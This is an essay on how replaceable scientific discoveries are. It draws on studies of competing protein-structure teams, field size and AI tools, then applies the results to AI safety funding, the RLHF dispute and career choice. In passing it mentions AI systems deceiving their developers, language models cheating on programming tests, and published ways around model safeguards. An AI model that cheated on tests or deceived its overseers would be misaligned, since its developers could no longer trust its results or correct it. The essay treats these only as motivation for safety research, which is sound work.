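Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether scientists compete more over work that looks important beforehand. They predicted how often other papers would cite each new protein structure, using only facts available before the work started, such as the protein's type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They then checked whether a second team had finished the structure before the first team's version came out.

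Among the most promising proteins, more than 10% of first structures had a completed competing structure, compared with less than 6% among the least promising. Human proteins, which have the most obvious medical uses, were 3.3 percentage points more likely than other proteins to have a completed competing structure.

The median group of matching proteins had only one submission, though Clancy points out that the busiest had almost 50. The average ranged from about 1.1 submissions for the least promising proteins to 1.5 for the most promising. So proteins that looked more important in advance did attract more rivals, but even among the most promising structures, about nine in ten had no completed rival project.

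The true effect is probably larger, because the predictions explained only about 18% of the variation in the structures' citation ranks, and scientists know things about a protein that no database contains. The data also exclude rivals who gave up before depositing a structure. Other evidence is consistent with the effect. Highly cited scientists report being scooped more often, and valuable patents block more later applications.

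Important work can still be the better choice for a researcher who wants to make a difference. Suppose other researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding an important result and a 3% chance of finding an ordinary one. They would take an average of 10 years to find the important result and 33 to find the ordinary one, so finding the ordinary result now brings it forward by 3.3 times as many years. Finding the important result does more good if having it is worth more than 3.3 times as much per year.

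### The cost of racing

Competition also lowers the quality of the work. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th. Teams finished the structures of the higher-ranked proteins about two and a half months sooner, but those structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on an index of quality.

To check whether the promising proteins were simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups. These publicly funded groups try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race. Their drop in quality was only about 0.3 standard deviations. If promising proteins were equally hard for everyone, competition explains the remaining 0.4.

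A survey experiment supports this explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. The biologists expected to finish in 11 months if they had read that a rival was very likely, and in 17 months if they had read that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks.

Later teams have made up about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again. But they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. So some of the duplication in this field wouldn't have been necessary if the first teams had taken longer.

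The link between importance and competition may be weaker outside structural biology. In the same survey, 8,237 researchers in ten fields answered questions about hypothetical projects. In every field, researchers thought a rival was more likely if they expected the project to be published in a leading journal, but the effect was largest in structural biology. The survey measured beliefs about rivals, and structural biologists, at least, are known to overestimate the risk of being scooped.

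### Importance that shows only in hindsight

Hill and Stein note that important projects attract more competition only if researchers agree on which projects are important. Clancy concludes that ideas are fragile when they are "important in retrospect but not in prospect". Few people work on them, so if one person gives up, another may not make the discovery for a very long time. He compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would have grown much the same way without any particular scientist, but whose branches and twigs would have grown differently.

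Suppose science produces 100 important results, and researchers could have foreseen the importance of half of them. If, without the original discoverers, other researchers had a 10% chance each year of finding each of these 50 results and a 2% chance of finding each of the other 50, then about 6 of the first 50 and 33 of the others would still be missing after twenty years. About 85% of the missing results would be ones that nobody had expected to matter.

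The protein data support the claim that work expected to be important attracts rivals, but they don't show how often people duplicate work that turns out to be unexpectedly important. Researchers could test that part of the argument roughly with Hill and Stein's data. Among proteins with low predicted citations, some structures must have become highly cited anyway. If Clancy is right, these should have had about as few rivals as the others in that group.

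His conclusion also needs a qualification. Some results become important because people's needs change, and people can then look for them or for a substitute. The delay is likely to be longer when a result matters but nobody knows there is anything to look for, as with gene exchange in bacteria.

### Problems, methods, accidents and new questions

The best data on duplication concern precisely stated problems. Hill and Stein chose structural biology partly because its problems have "one right answer", which makes it easy to tell when two teams have done the same work. A protein structure is both a measurement and the solution to a stated problem. For about 7% of the first structures in *Race to the Bottom*, a competing team had also completed the structure.

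Other measurements may be much easier or harder to duplicate, depending on whether anyone can repeat them later. Mathematical conjectures should be easy to duplicate, since anyone can read them and most require no laboratory. But mathematicians don't deposit unpublished proofs in a central archive, so it is hard to estimate a rate of duplication from cases such as O'Nan and Scott's theorem.

Most of the data on methods and tools comes from patents, which suggest that exact duplicates are rare but substitutes are much more common. Flow matching and RSA were each invented more than once in very similar forms, though these are hand-picked cases.

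Many people may be in a position to make the same accidental discovery, even if few would follow it up. Suppose 500 laboratories each have a 10% chance a year of seeing a strange effect, and one in a thousand of those that see it follows it up. About 50 laboratories will see the effect each year, but the chance that any of them reports it that year is only about 5%. Cases such as penicillin and emergent misalignment suggest that people who take an odd result seriously are often scarcer than the odd results themselves.

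New questions are probably harder to duplicate than answers, because people can't compete to answer a question that nobody has asked. Hill and Stein suspect that their findings apply less to the search for new lines of inquiry. Painter and colleagues came closest to counting duplicated questions when they searched for new technical terms in evolutionary medicine, few of which had more than one source. According to Clancy, they singled out just five terms that several people had introduced independently and that other papers then used in every later year. But a new term is not always a new question, and it is unclear how many terms with a single source also lasted.

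Once a question is familiar, many people may work on it in different ways. The machine learning papers that Zhong and colleagues compared were much more likely to share a problem than an approach. For someone who wants the problem solved, many of these papers may have a substitute, even though hardly any has a duplicate.

A synthesis, such as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, combines many results into one account. Suppose a synthesis has five parts, and each has an independent 80% chance of being found by somebody else within ten years. The chance that others find all five is only 33%, and someone must still combine them. Wallace reached Darwin's central idea but did not produce a comparable book. Losing a synthesis may matter less than this calculation suggests, because four of the five parts might be nearly as useful as the whole. The evidence on syntheses is historical judgment about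 a few famous works, which is much weaker than a count.

### Large fields and crowded problems

Adding people to a field makes its results easier to replace only if the newcomers work on the same problems as the people already there. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, with 900 spread evenly over 20 popular problems and the other 100 each working alone on a neglected one. Each researcher has a 2% chance of solving their problem. If 1,000 newcomers spread evenly over the popular problems, the chance that somebody solves a given popular problem rises from 60% to 85%. The chance for a neglected problem stays at 2%, so the people working on neglected problems are as hard to replace as before.

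Researchers in real fields do seem to concentrate their attention more as the fields grow. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of the citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it produced 100,000.

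| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Papers with a positive disruption score | 49% | 13% |

The times in the middle row are for papers published in 1980.

Chu and Evans suggest that readers who can't keep up with new papers rely on well-known ones. New ideas may also arrive so quickly that they crowd each other out before any spreads. In a large field, a paper that doesn't become famous almost immediately is therefore unlikely to ever become famous.

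These figures measure attention, and two papers can cite the same classic without duplicating each other. It is also uncertain whether growth causes concentration. Chu and Evans acknowledge that a field may instead grow because its researchers have settled on a productive set of ideas. The disruption scores are the weakest part of the evidence, because other researchers have found that longer reference lists can distort them.

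If Chu and Evans are right that readers in large fields are overloaded, researchers in those fields may also rediscover more of each other's results, because they can unknowingly repeat published work they have overlooked. The number of duplicates would then rise even if no more people worked on each problem.

### Whether AI tools increase crowding

AI tools could add to the crowding by drawing researchers to the same topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers, 310,957 of which used AI methods. The study used a language model to place papers on similar subjects close together in a mathematical space, then measured how widely batches of papers were spread. Papers that used AI were spread 4.63% less widely than other papers, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of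 over 200 subfields.

The main reason seems to be that AI methods need data, so people use them on topics where data are plentiful. Individual scientists have good reason to do the same, since those who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. But papers that used AI made up less than 1% of the total, so the comparison doesn't show that science as a whole narrowed. Most of the period studied also predates today's language models.

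An AI tool that supplies missing data can have the opposite effect. In July 2021 researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins whose structures had not been determined before then rose by 15–40% relative to research on other proteins. They found no such shift in early drug development. The rise in basic research is compatible with the earlier finding, because in both cases researchers chose topics with available data, and AlphaFold2 made data available for more proteins.

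Papers have also become more alike in their wording. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared 300 papers a year on each of eight topics with 3,000 papers from the previous five years. These numbers stayed fixed so that growth in the literature could not by itself produce more matches. The share of text that closely resembled a passage in an earlier paper averaged 0.43% in 2015–2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025. By then, a quarter of papers had at least one such passage.

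Some of the matching passages also made the same scientific point, about 26 pairs a year in 2015–2020 and 139 in 2025. Only about 5% of all the matched papers cited the paper they resembled, so the similarity does not come mainly from acknowledged borrowing. Language models probably contributed by spreading standard phrases, but the rise began in 2021, before most scientists used them for writing. Two passages that make the same point may still be background in papers with quite different results, so duplicated discoveries may have increased much less, or not at all.

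### Equipment, data and rare skills

The number of people interested in a problem can be far larger than the number who could solve it. Suppose 10,000 researchers want a certain result, and 5% of them have the necessary instrument, 10% have the data and 2% have the skills. If these are independent, we would expect only one researcher to have all three. But if everyone with the skills also has the instrument and the data, 200 people could do the work. A combination of common skills from separate fields can therefore limit the number of rivals more than a single rare skill.

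Important problems may attract few competitors if they are very hard. Membrane proteins make up nearly a quarter of all proteins and an even larger share of drug targets, but Hill and Stein report that they account for only 1.5% of the structures in the Protein Data Bank, because they are very hard to purify and crystallise. A researcher who can solve their structures probably has fewer rivals than the proteins' importance would suggest. Hill and Stein left these proteins out of their analysis, so it doesn't show how often teams race to solve them.

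Expensive equipment limits competition less if outsiders can use it. Crystallographers take their crystals to shared X-ray facilities, and replicating a typical structure costs about $120,000, which many laboratories can afford. If one company owns the only suitable machine or dataset, it may have no outside rivals, which would make it hard to replace. Each of its researchers would be easier to replace if dozens of colleagues might be able to do the same work.

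Skills are harder to share than machines. Clancy repeats Borjas and Doran's example of Kolmogorov and his student Arnold, who as a teenager solved a famous problem David Hilbert posed in 1900. The problem was available to every mathematician and widely known to be important. Borjas and Doran think American mathematicians did less in the areas Arnold and Kolmogorov developed because the Americans had no comparable pair. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one pair how rare such combinations are, or whether somebody with different skills would have found another way.

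The table lists these features, with a rating of the evidence that each one changes the chance of duplication. This evidence can be weak even when there is a good argument that the feature matters.

| Feature | Effect on the chance of duplication | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable importance | Raises it | Strong for protein structures; patents and surveys agree |
| Importance visible only in hindsight | Probably lowers it | Weak to moderate; a good argument without a direct test |
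| Stated problem with one right answer | Probably raises it | Moderate; good counts for proteins, but few comparisons with other types |
| Measurement | Raises it if others can repeat it later, lowers it if they can't | Moderate for proteins, otherwise argument |
| Method or tool | Exact copies are rare, substitutes more common | Moderate; patent records |
| Accidental finding | Depends on how many people could see the effect and would pursue it | Weak; individual cases |
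| New question | Probably lowers it | Weak; mostly argument |
| Synthesis | Lowers it for the whole, less for the parts | Weak; historical judgment |
| Many people on the same problem | Raises it | Strong in theory; fewer direct measurements |
| Large field | No clear effect by itself | Weak; the data measure citations, not duplicates |
| Widely shared AI tools | May raise it | Weak; topics narrowed in one study and broadened in another |
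| Scarce equipment or private data | Lowers it for outsiders, less for colleagues | Weak to moderate; argument and the shortage of membrane proteins |
| Rare combination of skills | Lowers it | Weak; individual cases |

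## What the base rates imply for AI safety research

Some safety results may be useful only if they arrive by a certain date. For example, a method for catching deception in AI systems would come too late if companies had already handed important decisions to systems that deceive them.

Let *T* be the number of years until the deadline, and *r* the expected number of times a year that others would find the result. In a continuous version of the constant-rate model, the chance that no one has found it after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The chance of rediscovery within a year is 9.5% at a rate of 0.1, 39% at 0.5, and 86% at 2.

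If a researcher finishes the result today, each day until the deadline is a gain only if nobody else would have found it by then. Adding up these chances from today to the deadline gives the expected speed-up within the window:

(1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*

The chance that the result would otherwise have missed the deadline is e^(−*rT*).

| Rate, *r* | Speed-up without a deadline | Speed-up, 3-year deadline | Speed-up, 1-year deadline | Chance of missing a 3-year deadline |
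|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 33 years | 2.9 years | 0.99 years | 91% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 2.6 years | 0.95 years | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 1.6 years | 0.79 years | 22% |
| 2 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.43 years | 0.2% |

A deadline reduces the effect of the rate on the speed-up. Without a deadline, a result with a rate of 0.1 has 20 times the speed-up of a result with a rate of 2. With three years left it has about five times as much, and with one year left about twice as much. But if all that matters is whether the result exists on the day of the deadline, the relevant figures are in the last column, where the two results differ by a factor of about 300.

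By this standard, most of the measured base rates are low. For a result to have an even chance of turning up within three years, others need about a 21% chance of finding it each year. The rates for ordinary papers and protein structures are well below that, and so is the 10% that Clancy tries out for important work. At 10% a year, there is a 73% chance that nobody else would find the result within three years. Machine learning may well move faster than the fields these rates come from, but the short lags between known duplicate discoveries in machine learning don't show how much faster.

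The formula also assumes that the researcher has already finished. If the project takes another year, someone else may finish first, and at most two useful years will remain. At a rate of 0.1, the expected speed-up falls from 2.6 years to 1.6. At a rate of 2, it falls from six months to 24 days.

### A crowded technique and a neglected question

If five laboratories are looking for a way to stop language models from cheating on programming tests, each has four rivals. If each rival would take two years on average to find one, *r* is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A high rate is reasonable here because cheating makes a commercial product worse, success is easy to measure, and many people have suitable models. Two teams published inoculation prompting, which addresses a similar problem, within a day of each other.

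At this rate, finishing now brings the technique forward by six months, and it would almost certainly have arrived within three years anyway. If two of the rivals give up, the speed-up rises to 11 months and the chance of missing the deadline to 5%. The estimate also depends on assuming that the rivals' chances are independent. If there is a 20% chance that all four are using an approach that can't work, leaving a rate of only 0.1, the expected speed-up is again 11 months, but the chance of missing the deadline is 15%.

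Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, described a much more neglected question on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023. His group wanted a mathematical theory of informal arguments, such as assuming two quantities are independent until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise. Its four full-time members had done about three years of work between them. Christiano said a doctoral student who spent two years on the problem might well prove nothing. He thought the work was unusual enough that it might not happen without his group, even if it was a good idea.

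If ten outsiders each had a 0.5% chance a year of answering this question, the rate *r* would be about 0.05. The speed-up would be 2.8 years, and the answer would otherwise have an 86% chance of missing a three-year deadline. The rate could be higher, since Christiano thinks the problem would appeal to theorists who don't care about AI safety. An AI system might also settle part of the problem quickly if somebody stated that part as a precise conjecture. At a rate of 0.3, the speed-up would still be 2.0 years, but the chance of missing the deadline would fall to 41%.

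All these figures are for work that succeeds. If the anti-cheating technique has a 60% chance of working and the theory 10%, their expected speed-ups are almost equal, at 3.6 and 3.3 months. But the chance that the result exists at the deadline only because of the work is 0.15% for the technique and 8.6% for the theory. A funder therefore needs to know whether a result would be useful throughout the window or only at its end.

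A low rate may also mean that other people considered the question and decided, perhaps correctly, that the answer would be useless.

### Who else might find the result

Any estimate of *r* depends on who might otherwise have found the result. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers, and governance, advocacy and other non-technical work has 500, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The figure for each organisation is the author's intuitive guess, based on team pages, LinkedIn and research output.

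The number of people in a specialty is more informative than the total. The analysis lists 122 people in groups it classes under interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and eight in active groups it classes under agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and choose. It lists three at Truthful AI, the group of Owain Evans, who worked on both emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. These figures are rough because the analysis gives each organisation a single label. For instance, all 40 people it counts at Anthropic come under interpretability.

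The total may be too low. One commenter noticed that the author's estimates for past years had gone up since the previous count, and suggested that the current number could be 50–100% higher. The figures for AI companies are especially uncertain. The analysis lists 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) counted about 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the analysis lists 15. Different definitions of safety work probably explain much of this gap. A broader definition might include people who check products for harmful answers, who may not be in a position to invent new training methods.

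*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that many academics outside the field do work that helps safety, though each contributes less on average than a researcher in the field. These academics could well rediscover a way to make models more reliable, but they seem less likely to rediscover a finding about AI systems that plot against their developers, unless such behaviour has already become a practical problem.

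The field's growth has a fairly small effect on the chance of missing a three-year deadline. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year. If *r* starts at 0.1 and grows at the same pace, the chance is 67%, compared with 74% if *r* stays at 0.1. Which problems the newcomers choose matters more, and many choose the same ones because they share research agendas.

A company may already have a result that it hasn't published. An outsider who publishes the same result then helps other companies but doesn't speed up the first. If only one company is close to building dangerous systems, the speed-up that matters is the one at that company, and a 30% chance that it already has the result makes the expected speed-up there 30% smaller.

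Published work gives some idea of what companies neglect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of corporate AI papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. That could mean others would rarely rediscover such work, though the academic share was only slightly higher, at 6%, and companies that fear lawsuits have good reason to study these risks privately.

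AI systems that do research could raise *r* sharply towards the end of the window. If *r* is 0.1 for two years and then 3 in the last year, the chance of missing the deadline is only 4%, compared with 74% if it stays at 0.1 throughout. The expected speed-up falls much less, from 2.6 years to 2.1. So even if AI systems would find nearly everything in time, human researchers can still do a lot of good by finding results that are useful straight away. Methods for checking the AI systems' research are a special case, because people need them before relying on those systems.

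### The dispute over RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then rewards the first model for answers that the second one scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards more ambitious ways of supervising AI. RLHF also helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, and some safety researchers think it did more harm than good by hastening dangerous AI. How much good or harm the work did depends on how soon others would have developed RLHF without it.

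In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) argues that others would certainly have used RLHF, or something that worked as well, once it mattered commercially. In a footnote that he added later, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

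Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He believed that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also denied that others were about to do the same thing. He said that a year and a half had passed between the two releases without any other laboratory focused on AI capabilities setting up RLHF, except Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

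The chance of nobody else doing it in a year and a half would have been only 5% if *r* had been 2, and 47% if it had been 0.5. The wait is therefore evidence against a very high rate at the time. But Christiano claims that the rate would have risen. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. They had much more reason to try once language models were good enough to sell.

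The two also disagreed about substitutes for RLHF. Christiano thought that training a model on good examples of dialogue would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT drew so much attention because it was easy to use and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Habryka later pointed to Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as an example of how badly a product could turn out without RLHF. His example relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that other models trained without RLHF did not.

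Their estimates differed less than one would expect from their arguments. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive 1–4 weeks later. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. For a field of 600 technical safety researchers, losing 1–4 weeks means 12–46 fewer person-years of work before powerful AI arrives, and losing 8–16 weeks means 92–185 fewer.

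Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that speeding things up is the main effect of most science and engineering. He is right that the first half of the argument fails, because his work would have made no difference only if others would have developed RLHF at the same time.

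The same work can also bring its benefits forward by more than its harms. Suppose that without Christiano's team, RLHF would have arrived in 2021 instead of 2019, and that language models were not good enough for a product like ChatGPT until 2022. The team's work would then have given safety researchers two more years with RLHF without bringing ChatGPT forward. This is close to Christiano's view. Habryka's view is closer to a case in which others would have started developing RLHF only in 2022 and taken a year, so the team's work brought ChatGPT forward by a year.

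Christiano had hoped to build on RLHF with methods such as having AI systems debate each other, but most of this follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3. He had underestimated the size of model it needed by a factor of about 100. He admits that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches better suited to small models, which weakens the case for starting early.

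RLHF is a simple idea with obvious commercial uses, so it seems very likely that someone would have developed it within a few years. Much of the dispute is about whether that would have taken months or years, and neither Christiano nor Habryka had good evidence on this.

### Speed-ups near a deadline

On the podcast, Christiano called RLHF "mostly a case of acceleration", and the same may be true of most safety work. But even a small acceleration can be valuable near a deadline. Suppose a safety method could be ready at any time from a year before the deadline to a year after it, with every date equally likely. Finishing it a month sooner raises the chance of having it in time by about 4 percentage points. Speeding up one part of the work has this effect only if that part was holding up the method. For example, finishing a training technique a month early doesn't help if people can't use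 it until somebody finishes a test for it.

Uncertainty about the deadline also makes results with a high rate more valuable, because powerful AI could arrive sooner than expected, before anyone else finds them. If the deadline has the same chance of arriving at any moment, and is three years away on average, the chance that it comes before anyone else finds the result is (1/3)/(*r* + 1/3). When *r* is 2, meaning that others would take about six months on average to find the result, this chance is 14%, compared with 0.2% if the deadline is certain to be exactly three years away.

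For many other results, it is misleading to say that the work merely speeds up discovery. When *r* is 0.1, others would almost always find the result eventually, but they would have a 74% chance of missing a three-year deadline, compared with 5% for a thirty-year deadline. People who agree on how replaceable a piece of work is can therefore disagree about whether it merely speeds things up if they expect powerful AI at different times.

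A result that would have come too late is a loss only if nothing else could do its job. If there is a 60% chance that an adequate substitute would be available, the 74% chance of not having the result in time becomes about a 30% chance of having neither the result nor a substitute. Substitutes are probably more common for techniques than for discoveries of unnoticed dangers, because several methods can often fix the same fault.

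### Replacing someone in a job

Someone considering a safety job needs to know what would happen to the post without them. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) revises an argument that the careers organisation had made in its early years. The argument was that a surgeon who saves 100 lives has a smaller impact than that, because another surgeon would probably have done most of the same operations. 80,000 Hours still accepts this, but says it had sometimes wrongly suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically close to zero. It apologised because that suggestion may have put people off jobs at valuable organisations.

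The true impact of taking a job is smaller than it first appears, but it could still be large. If the best candidate turns the job down, the employer may leave it unfilled. Or it may hire somebody much worse at the job. And if the best candidate accepts, the runner-up is free to do other useful work.

An invented example shows how much these effects can matter. The best candidate for a research post would produce 100 units of value a year. If she turns it down, there is a 70% chance that the runner-up takes it and produces 70 units, and a 30% chance that it stays empty. By taking the job, she adds 100 − (0.7 × 70) = 51 units. If the runner-up would otherwise do other safety work worth 40 units, her taking the job also preserves an average of 0.7 × 40 = 28 units of that work, for a total of 79. She should still choose a different job if she could add more than 79 units there.

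Finishing a project can free other researchers in the same way. In the example of the anti-cheating technique, the four rival laboratories would have worked for another six months, on average, before one of them succeeded. If they all stop when the technique is published, that also frees two team-years of work. This may be worth more than having the technique six months sooner, provided the laboratories have something useful to do next.

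### Harmful and mistaken results

The same arithmetic applies to harmful results. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards gives it to attackers about six months early at a rate of 2, and 2.6 years early at a rate of 0.1 with a three-year window. Developers also learn of the weakness sooner, so publication may still be worthwhile if they can fix it quickly.

Habryka complained that some defenders of RLHF work had used replaceability inconsistently. When discussing its harms, they said that others would do the work anyway, but when discussing its benefits, they said that it probably wouldn't happen without them. If the benefits and harms come from the same result, a researcher has to use the same rate for both.

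A high rate of replacement doesn't fully excuse doing harmful work. 80,000 Hours points out that if replaceability halves the effect of a very harmful job, the remaining harm is still large. It adds that under most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their consequences, shooting someone is wrong even if a hitman is about to do it anyway.

The harm from a wrong result depends on how soon somebody else discovers the mistake. If others would discover it at a rate of *c* per year and the deadline is *T* years away, people will rely on the result for an average of (1 − e^(−*cT*))/*c* years before the deadline. For a false claim that a model is safe, with *T* = 3, this is about six months if many groups check such claims (*c* = 2) and 2.6 years if hardly anyone does (*c* = 0.1). Neglected questions therefore offer the largest speed-ups, but mistakes about them also last longest. If a neglected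 result has a 70% chance of being right, and its benefits or harms would last 2.6 years either way, it does more harm than good on average when the yearly harm from a mistake is more than 2.3 times the yearly benefit of a correct result.
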